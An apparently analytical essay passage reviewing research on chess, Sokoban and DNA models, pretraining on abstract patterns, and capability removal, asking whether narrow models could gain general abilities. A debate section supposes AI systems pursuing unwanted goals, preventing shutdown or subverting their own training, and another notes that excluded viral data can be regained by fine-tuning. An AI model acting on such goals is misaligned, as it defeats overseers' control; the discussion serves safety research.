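One critic argued that Leela might only have learned patterns that span several moves, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a file for a rook. An algorithm should also work on unusual positions, so the critic tested the network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with one winning move. It chose the right first move in slightly more than half. But it solved long mates more often than short ones. Even in the mates it solved, it gave White only about a 40% chance of winning, whereas a player who had calculated the mate would have been certain of the win.

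One of the paper's authors replied that these problems were so hard that the network probably got many first moves right by luck, but thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

Later, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) traced look-ahead effects as far as the seventh move and found signs that the network considers more than one line of play. When a position had two winning lines, interfering with the squares of one often made the network choose the other. The third, fifth and seventh moves seemed to use similar machinery. However, the head that Jenner's team had singled out mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other patterns. A fully general procedure would depend less on the type of position.

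Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the solution and the final output did not. The look-ahead worked in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers weakened the network's preference for avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The search used in training would have put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training procedure was not at fault. The network had apparently learned a preference for safety that suits ordinary games but fails in these positions.

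This matters for safety because it means a model can have an ability that its answers don't show. It also shows that Leela's look-ahead is closely mixed with habits useful only in chess.

### Planning without a search to copy

Leela learned from the results of a programmed search, so its look-ahead might imitate that search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a cleaner case, a network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards alone, with no programmed search and no separate model of the rules. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

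The researchers used probes to read each box's planned route from the network. The network built several routes at a time, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers edited the representation of a plan, the network acted on the edited plan.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Giving the network six extra rounds of processing before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. But the researchers found no internal score for comparing complete plans, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves one plan instead of choosing among several.

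In a second paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism. The network stores its plan in grids of numbers, with separate grids for each direction. A high number at a square in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right. Other weights lengthen the path one square at a time. Obstacles put negative numbers into the grids, and these spread back along the path and erase its last steps:

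```
box → → → wall      the path meets a wall
box → →             the last step disappears
box → → ↓           a turn takes its place
```

When the researchers erased what the 59 path grids had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other grids lowered it by 10.5%. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied the path-lengthening weights by 1.4.

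Working from both ends and backing out of dead ends are standard search methods, and in this network they carried over to a much larger board. But the weights that lengthen a path also encode what a push does to a box. Someone who wanted to plan a train journey with this network would have to replace the directions, the obstacles and the effect of each step, which is most of what the researchers identified.

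By johnswentworth's definition, both networks are at the narrow end of general-purpose search. They accept many starting positions but have no input for setting a new goal. As a modest test of how far Leela's look-ahead can be redirected, its critic suggested fine-tuning it on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. The pieces and their moves stay the same, and only the aim changes. The author who had replied expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of the patterns it had already learned. Neither reported running the test.

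### What a chessboard can carry

Leela's input consists of twelve 8 × 8 grids of ones and zeros, one for each type of piece on each side, plus a few entries for castling rights and similar information. Its policy output is a score for each of the 64 × 64 pairs of squares, and the program removes the illegal moves. The input has no place for text, so neither a user nor a retrieval tool can give Leela a document, such as a page about computers.

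In principle, somebody could encode a message in the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard. Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so if any arrangement is allowed, a board carries 64 × log₂ 13 ≈ 237 bits, enough for about 30 letters in ordinary computer text. But Leela has never learned to connect arrangements of pieces with letters, so it would process the message as a strange position. The version that Jenner's team studied also keeps nothing from one position to the next, so a second board could not continue the message. By contrast, a DNA model has only four letters, but it reads long sequences and can pick up a rule from examples in them.

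The output is just as restrictive, since a chess network that knew everything about banking could still only propose chess moves. Leela's harmlessness is therefore weaker evidence for the missing-knowledge claim than it seems. The network lacks world knowledge, but its search also isn't clearly general, and it has no way to receive facts or act on them. We can't tell from its record which of these limits matters most.

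### The cost of teaching it language

Someone with Leela's weights could remove these limits by retraining it. They would have to change the input layer to accept words and the output layer to produce them. They would also have to replace the network's position codes, which mark the squares a piece could reach from each square, with codes for word order. The fifteen layers in between could stay, but many of their parts might be of little use for text. Jenner's team identified 78 of the 360 attention heads as following the moves of knights, bishops or rooks, and words in a sentence aren't related by such moves.

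The network would then need to learn the language. A common rule of thumb is twenty tokens of training text per weight, or about 2.2 billion tokens for 109 million weights. A new language model of the same size would need the same amount. The recovery ratio *c*/*C* would therefore be about 1 if nothing carried over from chess, or 0.9 if the chess layers saved a tenth of the training. Some saving is plausible, since both tasks involve combining information from distant positions, but none of these chess studies measured it.

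Turning Leela into a language model would cost little because the network is small. It is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and would probably end up about as capable. Converting a chess network as large as a current language model would cost close to what it costs to train a current language model. The cheap-supply claim therefore fails for Leela, on any reasonable guess about what carries over from chess. A person who wanted a dangerous model would do better to download an open-weight language model than to start from a chess network.

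### Barnett, Gillen and Simon on chess

The resources needed for retraining matter for misuse, but whether a much larger chess network might develop aims of its own outside the game is a separate question. It came up in a discussion of *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a report in which Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen argue that AI systems able to do large-scale new science will probably pursue unwanted goals. A critic named Simon offered chess as a counterexample. A program can choose excellent moves without, for instance, trying to prevent people from turning it off, and Simon thought that scientific research could work the same way.

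Barnett answered that chess programs don't develop goals about the real world because they are too dumb. He added that training in a limited field doesn't guarantee limited goals. If people discovered they were living in a simulation, they could easily come to want things outside it, such as making sure nobody switched it off.

The commenter Simon argued that training removes any thought that takes capacity away from chess, whatever the network's size. In Simon's view, even a huge network with capacity to spare would not be rewarded for thinking about the outside world, so such thinking could arise only by chance or as a side effect of thinking about chess. Simon accepted that it would be an advantage if it ever let the network subvert its own training, but expected training to eliminate it long before then.

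Gillen attributed the safety of current chess programs to two features of the game. It is easy to check whether a move is legal, so programmers can restrict the program to considering only legal moves. A model of the world beyond the board is also neither necessary nor useful for playing well.

Barnett's explanation is least convincing when applied to self-play. People who found out that they lived in a simulation would have some evidence for it, but a network that sees only its own games has almost no evidence of anything outside them, and a larger network would have no more. Games between people do contain traces of the players, such as fashions in openings and blunders under time pressure, and a network trained to predict human moves predicts better if it models them. Training on human games therefore lacks Gillen's second feature, even though the board and the rules are the same.

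Simon's argument fits the self-play case better, but the forgotten puzzles are slight evidence against it. Training left Leela with a tendency that makes it miss wins in some positions, so training does not remove everything unhelpful. That tendency was still about chess, and it presumably helped in ordinary games.

Researchers could test these explanations against each other by training self-play networks of several sizes with one extra input, such as the processor's temperature. In one version, the temperature would be unrelated to the game; in another, it would predict when the opponent's search was about to be cut short. Simon and Gillen should expect networks of every size to ignore the temperature in the first version and use it in the second. If the larger networks began to model the machine even in the first version, that would support Barnett's explanation. A third version could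 include a scoring error that awards a win after a long series of otherwise bad moves, to test Simon's claim that training blocks such a route before it leads to a win. Negative results from small networks would be weak evidence against Barnett's explanation, because Barnett could say the networks were still too dumb.

### From chess to science

All three explanations apply to formal proof search as well as to chess. Gillen and Simon disagreed about engineering. Simon suggested that an AI could design a fusion reactor for a simulated world that left out details such as how people might obstruct the reactor's construction. Barnett doubted that current simulations are good enough to produce a working fusion rocket, so the system would have to learn from real experiments. Gillen questioned whether reasoning about an imaginary world would be any simpler for a network than reasoning about the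 real one. He also thought that a system's usefulness would depend mainly on how well it handled new obstacles.

Barnett and Gillen's report explains why such obstacles matter. A person can bake a cake by following instructions, but nobody can write out the steps for curing cancer in advance. Researchers discover halfway through that they lack a fact or a skill, and have to acquire it or work around the gap. A system that does this work needs an input that can carry facts its designers did not foresee, so it can't be protected, as Leela is, by an input limited to a chess board.

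Simon's explanation covers more of science than the others, because it depends on what training rewards. It would apply to an assistant that proposes theories and is scored by a rule that leaves out their consequences. Simon conceded that a fully automated scientist would have to carry out real-world tasks and would be dangerous. The assistant, too, would have to read about the world to propose useful theories, and a person could misuse what it had learned even if it had no goals of its own.

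## A DNA model that learns from examples in its input

Leela reads one chess position at a time, so its input has no room for examples of a new task. Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute and its collaborators trained on DNA, can read a million DNA letters at once. Researchers have found that it can work out an unfamiliar rule from examples in its input, although nobody trained it to do so. Because its training data is DNA, it has very little knowledge of anything outside biology. Its developers also left some viruses out of the data for safety reasons, which leaves a small gap in its knowledge of biology.

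### The genomes Evo 2 learned from

DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, which come in four types, written A, C, G and T. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes Evo 2, a model trained to predict the next nucleotide in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Each nucleotide is one token. The training data came from bacteria, archaea (single-celled organisms that look like bacteria), bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi).

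Evo 2 is narrow in its subject, but it is as large as many general-purpose models. Its largest version has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. That training took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly two-thirds of the developers' estimate for the language model DeepSeek V3. Two smaller versions have 7 billion and 1 billion weights. The two largest versions accept up to a million nucleotides of input, and the smallest accepts 8,192.

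Evo 2 learned where genes begin and end from DNA without gene labels. It also learned that the same letters can mean different things in different organisms. Cells read a gene three letters at a time and stop at certain triplets. In most organisms these are TAA, TAG and TGA, but in the single-celled ciliates only TGA means stop. Brixi and colleagues inserted early stops into genes and measured the probability the model assigned to the altered sequences. The model applied the right code to each group, but for ciliates it needed between 4,000 and 8,000 letters of surrounding sequence, which suggests that it was inferring the code from its input.

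These data are far from meeting davidad's condition, because genomes are full of particular facts about life on Earth. But the data contain nothing about computers, money or governments. Their only human language is in labels that the developers added in a late stage of training, which give each organism's place in the tree of life, down to its Latin species name. The developers did not train the model to predict these labels, and the smallest version did not go through that stage.

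### Puzzles written in nucleotides

Most of the evidence for in-context learning comes from models trained on human text, and some researchers have attributed the ability to features of language, such as the way texts repeat a phrase structure with different words. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used the DNA model Evo 2 to test whether the ability could arise without language.

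The researchers needed tasks that both a DNA model and a language model could attempt, and where knowing biology or English wouldn't help. Each task was a hidden rule that turned one string of eight bits (zeros and ones) into another. They used 30 simple rules, such as reversing the string or filling it with whichever bit is more common, and 70 combinations of two simple rules. A program checked that no two of the 100 rules always gave the same output.

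One of the combined rules flips every bit and then sets the first half of the string to zeros. Applied to 01011100, it gives 10100011 after the first step and 00000011 after the second. To write the task in DNA, let A stand for 0, let C stand for 1, and put a G between examples:

```
01011100 → 00000011        ACACCCAA AAAAAACC G
11010010 → 00001101        CCACAACA AAAACCAC G
00110110 → ?               AACCACCA

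The model's input:
ACACCCAAAAAAAACCGCCACAACAAAAACCACGAACCACCA

The correct continuation:
AAAACAAC
```

The spaces and arrows are only for the human reader. The model gets one unbroken string of letters and has to infer both the rule and where each input ends and its output begins. Before each trial, the researchers' program randomly chose which nucleotides stood for 0, for 1 and for the separator. Todd and colleagues took the same precaution with the letters in their algebra experiment.

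For comparison, the team replaced the nucleotides with randomly chosen digits and gave the same tasks to Qwen3, a family of language models trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. They used versions that had been pretrained but not later trained to follow instructions. The largest version they used had 14 billion weights and took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, broadly similar to the number used for the largest DNA model.

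The researchers varied the number of examples in the input from 1 to 128, doubling it each time. They ran eight trials of every rule for each number of examples, and counted an answer as correct only if all eight bits were right. The query was never one of the strings in the examples.

### Accuracy with more examples and larger models

| Model | 1 example | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples |
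|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evo 2, 1 billion weights** | 13.1% | 18.2% | 23.8% | 30.8% |
| **Evo 2, 7 billion** | 14.5% | 22.6% | 29.8% | 41.0% |
| **Evo 2, 40 billion** | 15.0% | 21.6% | 28.9% | 41.1% |
| **Qwen3, 1.7 billion** | 13.1% | 16.4% | 20.4% | 28.5% |
| **Qwen3, 8 billion** | 13.5% | 19.6% | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| **Qwen3, 14 billion** | 14.0% | 20.6% | 25.5% | 33.8% |

Each of these figures has a standard error of two to four percentage points.

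The scores for a single example are less impressive than they look next to blind guessing, which would be right about 0.4% of the time because there are 256 possible answers. About a quarter of the correct answers are all zeros or all ones, and the models often produced such strings when they had little information. The gains from more examples are harder to dismiss. For comparison, Breslow and colleagues scored a method that always repeats the most common output among the examples, and its accuracy did not improve as examples were added. The largest Evo 2 model was clearly better than this method from 16 examples onwards, and the smallest from 64.

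Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples. For the largest Evo 2, each doubling added an average of 3.7 percentage points. The Evo 2 version with 7 billion weights scored ten points higher than the smallest at 128 examples, but the version with 40 billion did no better than the 7-billion one. Qwen3 continued to improve with size.

Rules that depend on more of the input were harder. Evo 2 was almost always right when the output was the same for every input, but only about a fifth of the time when it depended on all eight bits. On the rule in the worked example, which depends on four bits, Evo 2 scored 87.5% and Qwen3 scored 25%. Qwen3 did better than Evo 2 on rules that require counting, such as filling the string with the less common bit.

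It was also better at moving the whole string one place to the right. The researchers suggest that Evo 2 is weak here because such shifts are rare in surviving genomes. When a gene gains or loses a single letter, the cell misreads every later triplet, which usually ruins the protein. If the researchers are right, Evo 2's general ability still reflects the field it was trained in, as Leela's look-ahead does.

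Qwen3's scores in the table depend on how the tasks were written, so they don't show that training on DNA teaches this ability better than training on text. The base versions of Qwen3 copy a string easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples, but in the table's unfamiliar format the largest one copied correctly in only one trial out of eight. When the researchers wrote the tasks with ordinary zeros and ones, Qwen3's scores rose sharply, because its training text had included operations on bits. The researchers present the experiment as proof that Evo 2 can learn from examples in its input, and leave open which family of models does this better.

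Qwen3's performance jumped when the same rules were written in a familiar notation. A large part of its performance therefore came from familiarity with the subject, as people who think competence is mostly knowledge would expect.

### A general ability from almost no human text

The algebra model described earlier learned to infer rules from its input because its training problems required it to. Breslow and colleagues treat that as a separate phenomenon, since a model trained on sets of examples may learn to use them and little else. Evo 2's developers trained it only to predict DNA. Earlier work had shown that genomic models can repeat a sequence from earlier in the input, but repetition alone is not enough to flip the bits of a string the model has not seen.

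The Latin labels are unlikely to explain the result. The smallest version never saw them, and its accuracy still rose from 13.1% to 30.8%.

It is less clear why predicting DNA should produce this ability. The researchers favour the view that any large model will learn to infer patterns from its input if it has to predict a lot of richly structured data. They accept that particular features of the data may also be necessary and that genomes and human language may share them. One such feature may be variation in the genetic code, as seen in the ciliates. A model that predicts genes from thousands of species does better if it can work out from the surrounding letters which code applies, and the same skill would help with puzzles that give the letters new meanings. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one test would be to train a model only on species that share a single genetic code and see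 whether it learns less from examples.

Whatever the cause, a developer cannot assume that a model trained on one subject will lack general methods. The developers of Evo 2 did not set out to build a model that learns new rules from examples in its input, and they did not check for this ability when they tested its biological abilities. Breslow's team found it with a test designed for the purpose. A company that trained a large model on weather records or computer system logs could also have produced this ability without knowing it, and the researchers suggest studying both kinds of data next.

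### From a small rule to a body of knowledge

The experiment found a weak ability. Copying is about the simplest rule there is, and a person would probably get it from three examples, but after 128 examples the largest Evo 2 copied a new string correctly in five trials out of eight.

The rules are also very small. Picking one rule from a list of 100 takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information. A textbook of a million characters contains hundreds of thousands of bits even after good compression, and readers need its earlier chapters to understand the later ones. A model's success at inferring one of these rules is therefore weak evidence that it could learn a subject from a textbook in its input.

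Evo 2's input has room for a short novel. A nucleotide can carry two bits, so a million of them could encode about 250,000 characters of ordinary text. Brixi and colleagues also showed that Evo 2 can find a sequence of 100 letters hidden anywhere in a million letters of random DNA. The main obstacle is understanding the text, which takes more than finding a passage in it. If somebody encoded a chapter on computer networks as DNA, Evo 2 would have to learn English from the chapter before it could learn anything about networks. Drexler's argument about vocabulary applies here, because nothing in a genome reveals what English words mean.

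For a related reason, Breslow's team left out tasks that depend on meaning. A language model can infer from a few examples that it should answer each country with its capital, but it can name the next capital only if it has already learned it. The examples determine which of its learned facts the model uses.

A second experiment with Evo 2 shows this on a biological task. The team gave the version with 7 billion weights 251-letter stretches of human DNA and asked whether each was a promoter, a region where a cell starts to copy a gene. They left out promoters that contain a well-known marker because the marker would have made the task too easy. After each stretch came a label made of repeated nucleotides, and the meaning of the labels changed from trial to trial. Accuracy was 48.2% with one example, 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled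 the labels on the 16 examples, accuracy fell to 50.2%.

Evo 2 had already trained on human genomes and collections of known promoters. The examples may have taught it a little about promoters, or only which label meant "promoter". The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so it is not good evidence that a model can learn a new subject from its input. A better test would use a kind of sequence, from a harmless group of organisms, that the developers had deliberately excluded from the training data, and would compare the result with that of a model trained on the full data.

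### The viruses left out of the data

The Arc Institute released Evo 2's weights, code and training data for anyone to download. The developers had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes every virus that infects people, to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease. This policy began with an earlier model, Evo, which Nguyen, Poli and colleagues describe in *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo*. They trained Evo on DNA from bacteria, archaea, and the viruses and plasmids (small separate loops of DNA) found in them, and left out viruses that infect eukaryotes for safety.

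They checked the effect in three ways. The first was perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each step. A model that guessed evenly among the four nucleotides would have a perplexity of 4, and a model that always predicted the next one correctly and with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded viruses.

The developers also compared the model's probabilities with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. In bacterial and human proteins, variants to which Evo 2 assigns low probability tend to work badly, but the developers found no correlation for proteins from viruses that infect people. When they tried to make the model generate these viral proteins, its output matched the real sequences about as well as random output would.

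These results suggest that the exclusion worked on the model as released, and that Evo 2 did not infer the missing knowledge from its general knowledge of biology. This supports the missing-knowledge claim, because Evo 2 had trillions of letters of related material to reason from. However, the size of the effect is uncertain. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. Nobody can calculate a recovery ratio for Evo 2 either, because there is no control model.

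Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a particular task might get around the exclusion. Maiwald and colleagues later found that further training can undo much of the effect of filtering in biological models, and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found the same. Developers should therefore not rely on filtering alone.

### A gap in biology and a gap in everything else

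Evo 2 could probably learn the excluded genomes much more easily than facts about banks or computers. Those genomes use an alphabet that the model already reads and follow many of the same rules as the genomes it trained on, so further training can build on what it has learned. It has no such foundation for learning about banks or computers. Its input can technically accept English letters, since the Latin labels use them, but someone would first have to teach it English. By the rule of thumb of twenty tokens per weight, the largest version would need about 800 billion tokens of text, less whatever its DNA training saved.

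The Evo models show that a gap within a model's own field can still be wide. The earlier model could not predict how mutations affect human proteins, most likely because it had seen no human DNA. Nguyen and colleagues expected that more training on mammalian genes would help. Evo 2 can make these predictions, but its developers trained it from scratch on about thirty times as much data, so its success does not show that the gap could be closed with little extra training.

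The small gap matters more than the large one for misuse, because a misuser would need only the biology from the model. The large gap would matter if the model had goals of its own, because even a strong ability to learn from examples would give it no knowledge that people exist outside their genomes.

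## Models trained on abstract patterns before language

Evo 2 learned to infer rules from DNA, but it also learned many facts about organisms, and the two are hard to separate. Some recent experiments separate them by training a model first on sequences that contain no facts, such as balanced brackets or sorted lists, and then on ordinary text. The reduction in the amount of text needed after the first stage is an estimate of how much general machinery helps a model that still has to learn about the world.

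Training models on abstract patterns before language goes back to an experiment that went the other way, from language to other kinds of data. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) took GPT-2, which had learned from text, froze most of its weights, and retrained only the input and output layers and a few small components on tasks such as arithmetic, recognising images and predicting how proteins fold. The mostly frozen model did about as well as a transformer trained from scratch on each task, so some of what it had learned from text was useful for data without words.

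### The two-stage design

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, generated their first-stage data with very short programs. Some examples:

```
Set        1 2 2       → 1 2       drop repeats
Sort       3 1 2       → 1 2 3
Union      1 2 | 2 3   → 1 2 3     merge two lists, drop repeats
Stack      1 2 3 P     → 2 1       P removes the last item
Brackets   ( [ { } ] )             close in the right order
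```

The experiment then has four steps:

1. Train a new transformer to predict the next symbol in one kind of sequence.
2. Reset the numbers that represent each symbol, because a "3" in a sorting exercise corresponds to no English word. Keep the other weights.
3. Train the whole model on ordinary text.
4. Train a control model on text alone, and compare.

Before using any text, the team tried the method on tiny two-layer transformers. In one task, the model saw 30 pairs of symbols and then had to give the partner of one symbol. Models that had first trained on brackets were right 98% of the time, compared with 11% for models without a first stage. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within the first-stage sequences, so the benefit came from the pattern.

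No single kind of data helped with every task. Training on unions raised accuracy at multiplication from 43% to 64% but lowered accuracy at sorting from 83% to 17%. Models first trained on copying scored only 19% on the task with pairs. They scored 99% when the researchers kept only the attention layers, which move information between positions, and reset the rest. The first stage had apparently produced a useful skill in the attention layers, but had also changed the rest of the model in ways that interfered with it.

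### Automata and random networks

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used richer patterns in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly change state according to a rule based on their neighbours' states. Their grids had 12 × 12 cells with ten possible states, and each rule was a small neural network with random weights. Every training sequence had a new rule, so the model had to work out the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one.

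The team trained models with up to 3 billion weights on 164 million tokens of automaton data, then on ordinary text. These models reached the control models' final performance 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast and ended with 4 to 6% lower perplexity. Starting with automata even worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model early in its training on text mostly learns shallow local patterns, whereas each automaton forces it to find a hidden rule.

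They also counted attention heads that attend to an earlier match for the current token, a basic component of in-context learning. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many of these heads as models with random weights. This shows that the first stage of training produced these heads, but a comparison with untrained models can't show whether automata are better than text at producing them.

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tested a model on Wikipedia without training it on any text first. He passed random characters through neural networks with random weights, fed the results through further random networks, and trained a transformer on the output. The transformer then predicted characters from Wikipedia better than chance, and better than a simple statistical method that counts which characters follow which in the same passage. It could pick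 up regularities that many kinds of data share. For example, a character that is common at the start of a passage will probably be common later on. The model still failed on some very simple patterns, such as six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse.

Bloem's theory also shows what general machinery cannot supply. Imagine a predictor that averages over many possible sources of data and gives each source *c* a weight *w*(*c*). For any data *x*, the probability it assigns is at least *w*(*c*) times the probability that source *c* assigns. In bits:

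```
−log₂ P_average(x)  ≤  −log₂ P_c(x)  +  log₂(1 / w(c))
```

The left side is the total error of the general predictor. The first term on the right is the error of a predictor given the source from the start, and the last term is the upper limit on the general predictor's extra error. With 1,024 equally weighted sources, that limit is 10 bits, however long the data. But a program that writes a correct encyclopedia has to contain the encyclopedia's facts, so a general predictor would give it a tiny weight. The limit is then about as large as the information in the facts. So the theory gives no reason to expect that a good general learner could do without the facts.

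*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn to run programs without being taught facts about the world. The researchers trained a small transformer to carry out randomly generated, meaningless programs one step at a time, in a simple programming language that can express any computation. They used an additional method to keep the working text short. The model could then run human-written programs, including binary multiplication and a search for values that make a logical formula true. However, the search procedure came from the program in the input, so a user who wanted the model to plan something would have to supply both the planning method and the facts.

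### What ready-made machinery is worth

In these experiments, the recovery ratio *c*/*C* is the amount of text that the model with a first stage needs to reach a given loss, or average prediction error, divided by the amount that the model without one needs. 1 − *c*/*C* therefore estimates the share of text that the machinery from the first stage replaced.

In the smallest web-text experiment of Jiang and colleagues, the control model trained on 655 million tokens. After 2.1 million abstract tokens, another model reached the same loss with 55% of that text, or about 360 million tokens. Each abstract token therefore replaced about 140 tokens of text. The other results, with Lee and colleagues' speeds converted into percentages, were:

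| Study | Weights in the model | Text | Share still needed | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | about 0.1 billion | Web pages | 55% | 45% |
| | about 0.1 billion | Code | 67% | 33% |
| | about 0.1 billion | Mathematics questions | 86% | 14% |
| | 1.3 billion | Web pages | 66% | 34% |
| | 1.3 billion | Code | 75% | 25% |
| Lee and colleagues | 1.6 billion | Educational web pages | about 77% | about 23% |
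| | 3 billion | Educational web pages | about 62% | about 38% |

Jiang's team got the best result, slightly better than any in the table, by keeping only the first stage's MLP layers, which process each position separately. The small model then needed 42% of the web text. Bloem found a smaller benefit. After a first stage of about 20 million synthetic sequences, his model reached a similar level on real data about a million sequences sooner than one trained from scratch. The first stage therefore saves training overall only if people reuse it for many purposes.

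The cheap-supply claim requires a recovery ratio of perhaps a few per cent, and the ratios here are at least ten times that. These ratios also make it less likely that someone could turn a chess network into a language model with little text. Jiang and colleagues chose the kinds of data that helped most, and models trained on that data first still needed a large part of the text.

A model trained on all of mathematics might do much better, because its internal algorithms would be far more advanced than anything a model can learn from merging short lists. If it had learned from textbooks, it would also already know English. The models in these experiments had to learn vocabulary and grammar from the remaining text, so that text taught them much more than facts about the world. The model of 1930 in the next section is closer to the textbook-trained model, because it could already read when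 researchers taught it to program.

It is also unclear how the saving changes with model size. In Jiang's experiments on web pages, it fell from 45% to 34% as the model grew about tenfold, but the researchers also changed the amounts of abstract data and text. In Lee's experiments, it rose as the model grew from 1.6 to 3 billion weights. Nobody has tried either method on a model as large as today's leading ones.

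### Why loss is an imperfect measure

The percentages make the first stage look more powerful than it is, because loss falls very slowly late in training. In the web-text experiment with 1.3 billion weights, the first stage lowered perplexity from 28.8 to 27.3 with the same amount of text. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so it fell from 3.36 to 3.31, less than 2%. The control model would have needed a lot of extra text to make up this difference, which is why the saving in text is about a third.

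Loss is also an average over all tokens, and few tokens depend on any particular fact. Suppose 20 tokens in a 1,000-token article depend on facts. One model learns the facts and raises its probability for each of those tokens from 5% to 58%. Another learns no facts but gets better at grammar, raising its probability for each of the other 980 tokens from 50% to 52.6%. Each improvement lowers the average loss by about 0.05, but only the first model could answer a question about the article's facts.

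A model that reaches the control model's loss with 45% less text may therefore know fewer facts and make up for it with better grammar or better use of its input. Neither team compared what these models know. When the teams kept the amount of text the same, the gains on questions about the world were small. In Jiang's tests, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 37.3% to 38.2%. A useful next experiment would match two models by loss and test both on facts that appear equally often in their training texts.

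Loss can also fail to reflect improvements in a model's internal algorithms, because ordinary text rarely requires some of the most useful abilities. Most next words, for example, can be predicted without finding one symbol among 30 pairs. How much the improved algorithms help depends heavily on the task. Jiang's team also gave two small code models a set of short programming problems, with up to 80 attempts at each. The control model solved none, while the model first trained on abstract patterns solved some. On mathematical word problems, Lee's team found only a slight gain, from 36.6% to 37.9% with 32 attempts at each.

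### Skills that depend on simpler skills

So far, training on abstract patterns first has only saved time, since the control models could learn from text without it. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes a task that networks failed to learn at all from narrow data.

Each input is a row of bits, preceded by a few switches. Each switch selects a group of bits, and the network must say whether the number of ones in the selected groups is odd or even. A small version with two switches looks like this:

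```
Switches   Bits        Ones to count        Answer
1 0        100 110     first group: 1       odd
0 1        100 110     second group: 2      even
1 1        100 110     both groups: 3       odd
```

The main experiment used four switches and 64 bits. Each switch selected four bits, and nobody told the network which ones. With all four switches on, the answer depended on 16 bits. This combined task is very hard to learn directly because the last bit can always reverse the answer. A network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than guessing, so training gives almost no sign of progress. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four.

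The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one, and 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples. Another 40 networks trained only on the combined task, and none learned it in that many examples, although every example was relevant. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on the mixture learned the four simple tasks in an early layer and then only had to combine four answers. Consistent with this, networks with two hidden layers learned the combined task faster and more reliably than networks with one hidden layer.

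The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that developers can train self-driving cars without a broad collection of text. Leela, a chess network, also learned to look ahead by training only on chess. But a chess network sees easy positions as well as hard ones, so it may be able to learn the simpler skills it needs from its narrow data.

The same may be true of mathematics, where a developer can add as much arithmetic and elementary algebra as the model needs without teaching it anything about people. The problem is worse for a model that designs medicines, because its component skills might include reading research papers and judging whether an experiment is reliable, and the data that teach those skills are full of world knowledge. The experiment shows that a narrow skill can depend on broader training, but it can't show how often that training has to come from outside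 the field.

### Training broadly and removing knowledge afterwards

If some narrow skills require broad data, a developer who wants a strong narrow model may have to train a general one first and then remove the capabilities it shouldn't have. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning, or deleting parts of a network. They trained networks on two separate families of bit-counting skills, measured how much each neuron (a small computing unit) mattered to the family they wanted to keep, and deleted the least important neurons first.

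The two families often shared neurons. Even when the researchers deleted as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, they could often recover part of the unwanted one. They got better results by first training the network on the wanted skill with a penalty on the size of each neuron's weights:

```
minimise   L_wanted + λ × (sum of the sizes of all neurons' weights)
```

Here L_wanted is the error on the skill to keep, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron that doesn't help with the wanted skill adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks it towards zero. After this treatment, the researchers could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

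They also pruned Meta's language model Llama-3.2-1B to make a smaller model specialised in Python code. Pruning and then retraining on Python took less data than training a small model from scratch. But after moderate retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, which suggests that the knowledge of Python was spread throughout the network. The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so nobody knows how much of their other knowledge survived.

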